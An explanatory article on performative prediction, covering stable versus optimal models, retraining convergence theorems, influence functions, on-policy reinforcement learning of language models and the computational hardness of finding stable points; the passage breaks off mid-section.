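# Performative prediction and models that shape their own training data

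## What does it mean for a model to shape its own training data?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data their successors learn from. Most machine learning theory assumes that a developer fits a model to a sample from a fixed source of data, and that the model has no effect on what the source produces next. This assumption is nearly true for a rain forecast, but it fails when people or institutions act on a prediction and their actions affect the outcome.

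In the usual example, a bank trains a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default, and charges a higher interest rate to those with a high estimate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some of these customers default who would otherwise have repaid. The records the bank uses to train its next model then already contain the effects of the last one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field when it first appeared in 2020, opens with this example. The model can also affect the data in other ways. Customers may change their payment habits to lower their estimated risk, and a bank that turns applicants down never finds out whether they would have repaid.

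A language model that learns from its own graded answers shapes its training data more directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program graded them, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against test cases. The training algorithm then made the better answers more likely, and the updated model wrote the next answers. Over 10,400 steps the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it went back over its reasoning more often. The questions still came from the same pool, so the text the model trained on late in the run differed from the early text chiefly because the model had changed.

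*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats these two situations as the same feedback loop, in which the current predictor shapes the data and the predictor trained on that data shifts it again. We need the definitions to see how similar the two situations are.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss (a measure of its error) on a data point z. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying that model. They interpret the map causally, so D(θ) is the distribution one would observe after intervening to set the parameters to θ.

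The map depends only on the current model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that the environment therefore always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed. This is a simplification, since real borrowers presumably remember last year's rates, and later work relaxes it.

The strength of the feedback has a name too. A map has *sensitivity* ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

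W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, the data distribution doesn't depend on the model, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

Now suppose the bank has deployed a model φ and wants to judge a candidate θ on the records it has. What it can estimate is the *decoupled risk*,

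DPR(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ),

where E denotes an average over the draws. What it would experience after switching to θ is the *performative risk*, in which the same model produces the data and makes the predictions:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

A good model can be defined in two ways. A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that θ_PS induces, that is, if θ = θ_PS minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ). A model θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk PR(θ) of all models. Stable models are the fixed points of *retraining*, in which a developer fits a new model fully to the data induced by the last one, deploys it and repeats. Retraining converges to a stable model when the feedback is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

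Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), one only has to collect data under the current model, fit the best model to them and see whether it beats the current one. Certifying an optimum requires knowing how other models would perform after their own deployment, which one generally cannot learn from those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected after deployment give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

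### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues separate the two ideas with a small example that one can solve by hand. Each flip of a coin comes with a visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the chance of heads is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The forecaster's model is f(X) = 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error (Y − f(X))². Here μ is the feature's effect regardless of the forecast, θ is the forecast's deviation from one half, and ε is the fraction of that deviation that is added to the coin's probability. This ε is also the sensitivity of the map. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

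Before anyone issues a forecast, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1. A forecaster who fits a model to these flips and ignores feedback gets θ = μ = 0.2. Deploying this model raises the chance of heads to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the forecast is still 0.70. Refitting gives θ = 0.24, which raises the chance of heads to 0.748, and the next two refits give θ = 0.248 and θ = 0.2496. The sequence converges to the only stable point in this example, where θ = μ + εθ and therefore θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point, the forecast and the chance of heads are both 0.75.

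For the optimum we need the risk itself. Expected squared error is the sum of the coin's own variance and the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance of heads. If φ is the deployed model, this comes to

DPR(φ, θ) = 1/4 − (μ + εφ)² + (μ + εφ − θ)².

The formula is the same for X = −1, by symmetry. Retraining holds φ fixed and picks θ, so it can only shrink the last term, and it does so by setting θ = μ + εφ. If instead we set φ = θ, because the model that forecasts is the model that moves the coin, the expression becomes

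PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and its minimum is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The best model is the one whose forecast is furthest from the truth because a lopsided coin is easier to predict than a fair one, and a larger θ makes the coin more lopsided. At the stable point the forecast already matches the coin, so a small change in θ gains nothing through better fit. But raising θ also makes the coin more predictable, and the derivative of the risk through this effect is −2εθ = −0.1. Raising θ therefore lowers the risk until θ = 0.333, where the added error from overshooting the true chance offsets any further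 gain from a more predictable coin.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes *learning* and *steering*. A developer who retrains is only learning, because each round takes the latest data as given. If the developer deployed the optimal model in this example and then retrained, the first refit would give θ = 0.267 and later refits would return to 0.25. Steering is not obviously desirable outside coin problems. For example, a lender could in principle improve its forecasts by setting rates so high that doubtful borrowers were almost certain to default.

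### Origins, and the difference from ordinary drift

The worry is much older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it is about, and concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting work. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will still come true after publication, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In sociology, Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) retells his parable of depositors who fear that a bank will fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The closest precursor within computer science is strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo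 and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which leads parents to buy books that nobody reads. Perdomo and colleagues' framework includes strategic classification as a special case, but also covers predictions that nobody tries to game. For example, drivers who all take the route that an app predicts to be fastest will congest it without meaning to. By 2026 the subject had reached the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, for which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) is a companion article.

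Data also shift for reasons unrelated to the model, and the general name for such change is concept drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where an ageing population changes the pattern of readmissions, whatever the hospital predicts. A readmission model that triggers extra care for high-risk patients also changes the pattern, by preventing some of the readmissions it predicted. In both cases the developer may see only that the old model has become less accurate, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a standard drift detector cannot distinguish between the two causes. The distinction matters because an ageing population keeps shifting the data regardless of which model the hospital deploys. If the model is the only cause, the developer's choice of θ determines the distribution, so it makes sense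 to look for a model at which the data stop shifting.

### Which examples made the model what it is?

The definitions so far describe whole models and whole distributions, but developers often want to know which training examples are responsible for a particular behaviour a model has learned. For a fixed dataset, the standard tool is the *influence function*. Koh and Liang (2017) adopted it from robust statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, crediting earlier work by Cook and Weisberg.

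Give each of n training examples a weight w, normally 1, and let θ̂ be the model that minimises the weighted average loss. At the minimum the weighted gradients of the loss add up to zero. If we raise the weight on one example z slightly, the minimum has to move to restore that balance, and differentiating the condition shows how far:

dθ̂/dw = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂)/n.

∇ℓ(z; θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z, which determines the direction in which the example moves the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the dataset. The more sharply that loss curves, the less a single example moves the parameters. Deleting the example lowers w from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect of deletion is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Multiplying by the gradient of a particular prediction's loss gives the estimated effect on that prediction's loss.

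In the coin example, suppose a forecaster has 1,000 flips recorded before any forecast was issued, and they give θ̂ = 0.2. For a flip with X = 1 that landed heads, the gradient is −0.6 and H is 2, so the influence is 0.6/(2 × 1,000) = 0.0003. By the formula, deleting the flip therefore lowers θ̂ by 0.0003, while an exact refit lowers it by 0.0003003.

The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model that sits exactly at the minimum. Under those conditions, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining when they deleted one influential image at a time from the training data of a simple handwritten-digit classifier. They also got useful estimates for a neural network, where the assumptions fail. The derivation also assumes that the other 999 flips stay the same when the weight on one example changes, which is easy to miss because it is so natural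 for a fixed dataset.

### A language model trained on its own outputs

In the DeepSeek run, the other examples change because of how the training loop works. A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the model's *policy*. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by where the responses come from. Off-policy methods update the model on responses from elsewhere, such as human demonstrations or the output of a stronger model. *On-policy reinforcement learning* updates the model on responses it has just sampled.

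The loop starts with a batch of prompts. The model samples one or more responses to each, and a grader assigns each response a reward R(x, y). The grader may be a program, as in the DeepSeek run, or a second model trained to imitate human preferences. A sampled response together with its reward is a *rollout*. Training aims to raise the average reward J(θ), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the gradient in a few lines. For a single prompt,

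∇J(θ) = Σ R(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x) = Σ π_θ(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x),

where the sums run over all possible responses. The second step uses only the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value. It is useful because the last expression is an average over the model's own responses, which one can estimate by sampling a few. The factor ∇log π_θ(y | x), called the *score function*, is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more likely.

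The resulting *policy-gradient update* for one rollout is

θ ← θ + ηA ∇log π_θ(y | x),

with learning rate η. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than some baseline. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, takes the baseline from the other responses to the same question: it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal until the model has changed enough to get it right at least once. What the model can learn from a question thus depends on what it has learned already.

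DeepSeek also subtracted a *KL penalty*, with a small weight κ of 0.001, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. The company generated 8,192 responses at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had written them. Training described as "on-policy" tends to be only approximately so in practice.

Each rollout in this loop updates the model's parameters, as any training example does, but it also affects later rollouts because the updated model generates them. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with a two-round example. A learner chooses between two slot machines, sees a payoff, updates its policy and chooses again. To measure the first round's contribution, we can lower its weight and calculate how the final policy changes. In doing so, we can either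 keep the second round as it was recorded or let the altered learner choose again, in which case it may play the other machine. These two procedures can give different answers here, although they would be equivalent with a fixed dataset.

Developers run into a practical version of this when a trained model does something they did not intend. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known behaviour in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then tried to trace it back with existing attribution methods. In two of three runs, ranking the training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did at least as well as the best of those methods. Better estimators might improve on that, but before anyone can judge an estimate, they have to define what a training example caused when it also changed which examples came next.

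## When does repeated retraining settle on a fixed point?

In the coin example, retraining started 0.05 away from the stable point. Each refit then cut the gap to one fifth of its previous size, first to 0.01, then to 0.002 and 0.0004. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a stable model in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their theorem requires one assumption about the distribution map and two about the loss.

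### The assumptions

The assumption about the map is ε-sensitivity, the limit on how far the data can move per unit change in the model. It rules out a population that reacts abruptly when a parameter crosses a threshold. An equivalent form is more useful in proofs. If any quantity computed from a data point changes by at most one unit when the point moves by one unit, then its averages over D(θ) and D(θ′) differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.

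*Joint smoothness* limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. For some number β,

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

The gradient of the loss at a data point determines how that point changes the parameters during training. Under joint smoothness, a slight change in a borrower's record changes its gradient only slightly.

*Strong convexity* means that the loss curves upwards everywhere, at a rate of at least γ:

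ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

The right-hand side is the tangent to the loss at θ′ plus a parabola, so the loss curves upward at least as sharply as that parabola and has a single lowest point. Adding a constant slope s to the loss moves that point by at most s/γ.

These three facts suggest the result. If the deployed model moves by a distance d, the data move by at most εd, the gradient of the average loss changes by at most βεd, and the best fit moves by at most βεd/γ. So if εβ/γ is below 1, two refits are always closer together than the two models that produced their data.

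### The contraction theorem

Let G(θ) be the model that a full refit returns after the developer has deployed θ. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models, and that when εβ/γ < 1, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model.

For the proof, call the two refits a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). Let f be the average loss on D(θ), which a minimises, and let g be the average loss on D(θ′), which b minimises. Strong convexity gives a lower bound on the slope of f at b. Since a is the bottom of the bowl and the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least γ,

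(b − a)·∇f(b) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

The same slope for g cannot be positive, because b is the bottom of g and a step from b towards a would otherwise lower it:

(b − a)·∇g(b) ≤ 0.

Now f and g average the same loss over different data, so the two slopes can differ only as far as the data do. By joint smoothness, the quantity (b − a)·∇ℓ(z; b) changes by at most β‖b − a‖ when z moves by one unit. By ε-sensitivity, its averages over D(θ) and D(θ′) therefore differ by at most εβ‖b − a‖‖θ − θ′‖. Putting the three facts together,

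γ‖b − a‖² ≤ (b − a)·∇f(b) ≤ εβ‖b − a‖‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ gives the inequality in the theorem. Strong convexity keeps the two refits together, and the shift in the data drives them apart.

Banach's fixed-point theorem does the rest. If a map shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads there from anywhere. A fixed point of G is a stable model by definition. After t rounds,

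‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

With a factor of 0.5, retraining needs 10 rounds to cut the distance to a thousandth of its initial value. With 0.9 it needs 66, and with 0.99 nearly 700. In the coin example β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2, the one fifth we saw. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem that satisfies all the assumptions and on which retraining is no faster than the theorem's rate, so that rate is the best possible in general.

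A developer cannot get below the threshold by changing the units of the parameters. If we double their scale, ε halves, but γ falls by a factor of four and the relevant β by a factor of two, so εβ/γ stays the same. Adding a penalty on large parameters does lower εβ/γ by raising γ, but the model then fits the data less closely. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the factor also falls, to (1 − α)εβ/γ, if a share α of the data does not respond to the model. A bank with 60% unresponsive applicants could tolerate a sensitivity 2.5 times as high.

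The basic theorem assumes that the data depend only on the latest model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues recount, later work extended it to populations whose behavior also depends on their past behavior, such as one in which only some applicants react in each round and the rest behave as before. Under a similar limit on sensitivity, retraining then converges to a stable pair of a model and a data distribution that reproduce each other.

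### Taking one gradient step at a time

A full refit in every round is expensive, and many training procedures take only a small step before they collect new data. *Repeated gradient descent* takes one step on the data that the current model induces:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The gradient here is computed with the data held constant, so this procedure, like retraining, ignores the model's effect on the data. Both have the same fixed points, the stable models.

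Perdomo and colleagues first proved that gradient descent converges under a stricter condition, ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)), for step sizes η no larger than 2/(β + γ). Even for tiny steps, this requires ε < γ/(β + γ), which is ε < 0.5 in the coin example, whereas retraining is guaranteed to converge for ε < 1. They left open whether gradient descent needs a smaller ε than retraining. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) showed that it doesn't, because ε < γ/β is enough when the step size is suitably small. Beyond that threshold, gradient descent fails on some problems at every step size.

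The proof shows how feedback weakens training. On a fixed dataset, the curvature γ pulls the parameters back towards the minimum. When the data move with the model, their shift cancels up to εβ of that pull, leaving at least γ − εβ. For the coin, the recommended step size is about 0.19, and each step leaves 69% of the gap to the stable point. Gradient descent needs 19 steps to cut the gap to a thousandth of its original size, while retraining needs 5 rounds.

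### What goes wrong without each assumption

Even very weak feedback can keep retraining from settling, depending on the loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a model that has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. The loss is ℓ = βyθ, and after the developer deploys θ, the outcome y is always εθ. This loss is smooth and convex, but it is linear in θ, so γ = 0.

Suppose the developer starts at θ = 0.001 with ε = 0.01. The outcome is then 0.00001, which is positive, so the loss rises slightly with θ and the best fit is the lowest value allowed, −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, and the best fit becomes +1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although there is a stable point at 0. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the refit depends only on the sign of the outcome.

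Adding a little curvature to the loss, in the form of (γ/2)θ², fixes this. The refit after deploying θ is then −(εβ/γ)θ, as long as that lies within the allowed range. With β = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, retraining goes from 1 to −0.1 to 0.01 and quickly converges to 0. Strong convexity can therefore determine whether retraining converges, whereas in supervised learning on fixed data it mainly makes optimisation faster.

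Small gradient steps would also make the example converge, since each one moves θ a little way towards 0. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that such steps diverge on a similar loss, ℓ = −βzθ with z = 1 + εθ. Each step increases a positive θ, and by more as θ grows, so θ increases without limit for any positive ε and any fixed step size.

Smoothness is also necessary. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², which is strongly convex but has a kink where yθ = −1. As before, deploying θ gives the outcome y = εθ. If C is large, the refit is always at the kink, θ = −1/y, which is very sensitive to y when y is small. With ε = 0.01, deploying θ = 2 gives y = 0.02 and a refit of −50. Deploying −50 gives y = −0.5 and a refit of 2, so retraining alternates between the two values.

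An example with squared loss (y − θ)² and an outcome that always equals 1 + εθ shows that the limit on ε is also necessary. Here β = γ, and each refit sets θ to 1 + εθ. When ε = 2, retraining from 0 produces 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving away from the stable point at −1. When ε = 1, each round adds 1 and no stable point exists. A stable point may also not exist if the map is discontinuous. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example of this in which the optimal model is still easy to find.

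These are worst cases, and the condition εβ/γ < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for retraining to converge on a particular problem. How much the condition matters in practice depends on how far realistic problems are from the worst case.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested this on a simulated credit market. They used records of 18,357 people from a dataset on the competition site Kaggle. About 45% of these people had defaulted on a loan. Each record has ten features, such as age, monthly income and number of credit lines. The lender fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict default.

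Applicants can alter three of the features: their use of existing credit, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk but finds changes costly, and so picks new features x′ to maximise

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ for the features that the applicant can alter. The whole population therefore shifts in proportion to the model's coefficients θ, which makes the map from θ to the data distribution ε-sensitive. Altering these features doesn't change whether someone defaults, so applicants in this simulation only disguise their risk.

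In Perdomo and colleagues' experiments, retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. The theory guarantees convergence over a much narrower range of ε than the experiments showed. On the original data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put β at 4.72 and γ at 0.054, so the guarantee requires ε below about 0.011. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 qualified. The guarantee thus covers only applicants who barely react, since the features were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 1 at this ε makes an applicant change a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the condition known at the time.

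Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator with ε = 100, about 9,000 times the threshold, and found the stable point by retraining until convergence. One likely reason retraining converged so far above the threshold is that γ includes only the curvature from a penalty on large coefficients, while the data also add curvature. Another is that β reflects all ten features, but applicants alter only three.

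The simulation is good evidence that the condition can be much stricter than necessary, but it is weaker evidence about real lenders because the researchers chose how applicants respond. Most experiments in the field have this limitation. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a lender sees only the data that results from the model it deployed, and that borrowers may take years to change their finances before they reapply.

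### Deploying after every sample, or waiting

The results so far assume that the developer sees the whole distribution D(θ) in every round. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining on finite samples also gets close to the stable point if ε < γ/(2β), but their result requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For a record with ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of samples by about 2¹¹, or 2,048.

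Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this exponential requirement by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one sample at a time. The developer then has to decide when to deploy the updated model. *Greedy deployment* releases the model after every update, so each sample comes from the distribution that the newest model induces. *Lazy deployment* keeps the released model fixed while a working copy takes many updates, then releases the copy.

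Both converge to the stable point when ε < γ/β and the noise in the gradients is bounded. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable point after k steps falls in proportion to 1/k, the usual rate for this kind of loss on fixed data. Feedback increases the constant, which contains 1/(γ − εβ)². If εβ is 90% of γ, the bound is about 100 times as large as without feedback.

Lazy deployment imitates retraining. If the working copy takes enough updates, it ends up near the best fit to the current data, and the contraction theorem applies. After release k, the developer collects a number of samples proportional to kᵅ before the next release, for some chosen α > 0. The squared distance after k releases then falls at a rate of about 1/kᵅ. To reach a squared distance of 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 samples and 10,000 releases, while lazy deployment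 with α = 2 needs on the order of a million samples but only 100 releases. A higher α brings the sample count closer to that of greedy deployment. These figures leave out constants, which may be large.

Lazy deployment therefore suits a bank, for which each release is costly and past records are plentiful. It also copes better with strong feedback, because the data distribution stays fixed while the working copy trains between releases, so its progress doesn't depend on ε. In the credit simulator experiments, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak (ε = 0.001), and lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100, where neither method has a guarantee.

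### Neural networks

All of these guarantees require the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, and for neural networks it isn't. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. Several parameter settings therefore usually reach the lowest possible loss, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum. Measuring feedback per unit of parameter change is also awkward, because borrowers react to the predictions and not to the weights.

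Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore work with predictions instead of parameters. Their loss only has to be strongly convex in the prediction, which holds for squared error whatever model produces it. In exchange, they make a stronger assumption about the data. If two models make predictions f and f′, with an average squared difference of ‖f − f′‖², then

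χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε_χ‖f − f′‖².

The χ² divergence on the left compares how probable each data point is under the two distributions. It is infinite if one distribution produces points that the other never does. The model may therefore change how common existing kinds of record are, but it cannot create new ones. This excludes the credit simulator above, where every change of model moves applicants to slightly different feature values.

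Let M be the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ the curvature of the loss in the prediction, and C a bound on how much the model can change the weight of any region of the data. Retraining then converges to a unique set of predictions if

√(C·ε_χ)·M/γ < 1.

Mofakhami and colleagues show that using the Wasserstein distance here would not guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, a single positive number s scales both the model's predictions and the features that the model induces. Each refit replaces s with 3.75/s, so s can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, however small the sensitivity.

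The condition as stated also requires that the average of any two available models is available, which generally fails for networks of a fixed size. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the loss is squared error and the left-hand side is below one half, retraining converges to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. This neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the best possible predictor.

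They tested this with a small network of six hidden units on the same Kaggle data. In their simulation, a lender rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the network's output plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant redraws the alterable features at random. The theory guarantees convergence for δ above about 0.67, and the network did settle when δ was 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.7 the lender rejects every applicant at least 70% of the time, and the network's output can raise that rate by at most 30 percentage points, so the guarantee again covers only fairly weak feedback.

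Khorsandi and colleagues later loosened these conditions somewhat. They removed the constant C by measuring differences between predictions on the data that the model induces, and proved that the resulting threshold, √ε_χ·M/γ < 1, is tight for ordinary retraining. They also showed that retraining can still converge above this threshold if the developer fits each new model to the average of the last two rounds of data, which damps oscillations. When C is close to 1, this raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155.

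*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) uses a kernel method for nonlinear problems. The method fits a linear model after mapping the data into a space with many more dimensions, so the loss stays strongly convex in the parameters. The paper defines sensitivity by how much prediction errors change between two induced distributions. Retraining converges if this sensitivity, multiplied by the weight the user places on fitting the data, is below 1. The user can lower the weight to meet this condition, but a model that hardly fits the data is stable only because it barely responds to changes in the data. The result doesn't extend to neural networks, which learn their own features.

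All of these results for nonlinear models assume that each refit finds the exact minimum. That is feasible for the kernel method, whose loss is convex, but unrealistic for a large network. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) comes closer to ordinary practice by analysing stochastic gradient descent. Its results cover any smooth loss, convex or not, that is also bounded or doesn't change too quickly with the data. On a fixed dataset, one can prove progress by showing that the average loss falls. This argument fails when the model affects its own data, because the expected update may not be the gradient of any function. Li and Wai instead track a quantity that itself changes over time.

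This analysis also requires a weaker notion of fixed point. At a *stationary performatively stable* model, the average gradient on the model's own data is zero, so training does not move it in any direction on average. A different model may still fit those data much better. Greedy deployment approaches this condition at a rate of 1/√T after T updates, but only to within a squared gradient proportional to ε. With lazy deployment, the remainder is proportional to ε², which is smaller when feedback is weak. The guarantee becomes gradually less informative as feedback gets stronger, with no sharp threshold.

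## What happens when the model's influence on its data is strong?

Retraining provably converges when εβ/γ is below 1, but there is no finite ε for an institution that acts only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Suppose a school predicts that each pupil will graduate with probability θ, and gives extra help if θ ≤ 1/2. Suppose also that pupils who get help always graduate and those who don't always drop out. The outcome y is then 1 when θ ≤ 1/2 and 0 when θ > 1/2. The school's loss is the squared error (y − θ)².

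If the school forecasts 0, every pupil gets help and graduates, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. Then nobody gets help and nobody graduates, so retraining changes it back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Retraining moves any forecast up to 1/2 to 1 and any higher forecast to 0, so no stable model exists for a better algorithm to find. There is an optimal model, θ = 1/2, with a risk of 1/4.

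Perdomo and colleagues introduced this distribution map, without the school example, to show why their theory needs a limit on sensitivity. Real data can contain such jumps too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites researchers who found that the likelihood of graduating in Wisconsin public schools jumps at the cutoff below which pupils are assigned help.

### When a stable model exists but is hard to find

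If the data respond strongly but without jumps, a stable model usually exists. Perdomo and colleagues proved this for any finite ε, if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a bounded set. Retraining may still move away from the stable model, as it did when the outcome was 1 + 2θ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, so it is unlikely that any efficient algorithm can find one in general.

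PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution because each can be represented as finding the end of a path in a huge network. Each point in the network has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. If we start at a point with an arrow out but none in and follow the arrows, we must eventually reach a dead end, which is a solution. A short program can compute the next arrow from any point, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works for every such network. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class.

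The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game such that no player gains by changing only their own. Farina notes in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that every known proof that such equilibria exist in general relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, a continuous function from a bounded, closed, convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

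Stable models are fixed points too. Suppose the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and deploying θ always produces the single data point z = g(θ). Retraining on that point gives g(θ), so a model is stable exactly when g(θ) = θ. Since g can be any continuous function from the parameter set to itself, a general method for finding stable models would also find Brouwer fixed points.

The hard problems can have a ratio εβ/γ only slightly above 1. We can replace g(θ) with (1 − λ)θ + λg(θ) for a small λ. The new map has the same fixed points as g, but each refit moves the model only a fraction λ as far. If g changes by at most L per unit of θ, the new map's sensitivity is at most 1 + λL, which is close to 1. However, g can move a model by τ/λ when the new map moves it by only τ, so we have to solve the new problem much more accurately to learn anything about the old one.

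Anagnostides and colleagues therefore state their result in terms of a tolerance τ, roughly how far a model can fall short of the best fit to its own data. They show that finding a τ-stable model is PPAD-hard even among problems where εβ/γ is at most about 1 + 68τ, or 1.068 for a tolerance of 0.001. An algorithm can find such a model in polynomial time if the ratio exceeds 1, the threshold for retraining, by no more than an amount proportional to τ⁴.

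Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack efficient algorithms. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 28 November 2026) described as unsolved. But a second result doesn't depend on unproved conjectures like this one. If an algorithm can learn about the distribution map only by deploying models and looking at the refits, the number of refits it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

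The hard cases include some with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. Without limits on the parameters, finding a stable model in these cases would only require solving a system of linear equations. But each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, and the hard part is working out which parameters end up at 0 or 1.

### Choosing among models at random

Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo avoid both problems in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the developer randomise. For each pupil, the school draws a model θ from a mixture μ and uses its forecast, and the pupil responds to that forecast. The mixture is τ-stable if no single model would have had an average loss more than τ lower on the resulting data:

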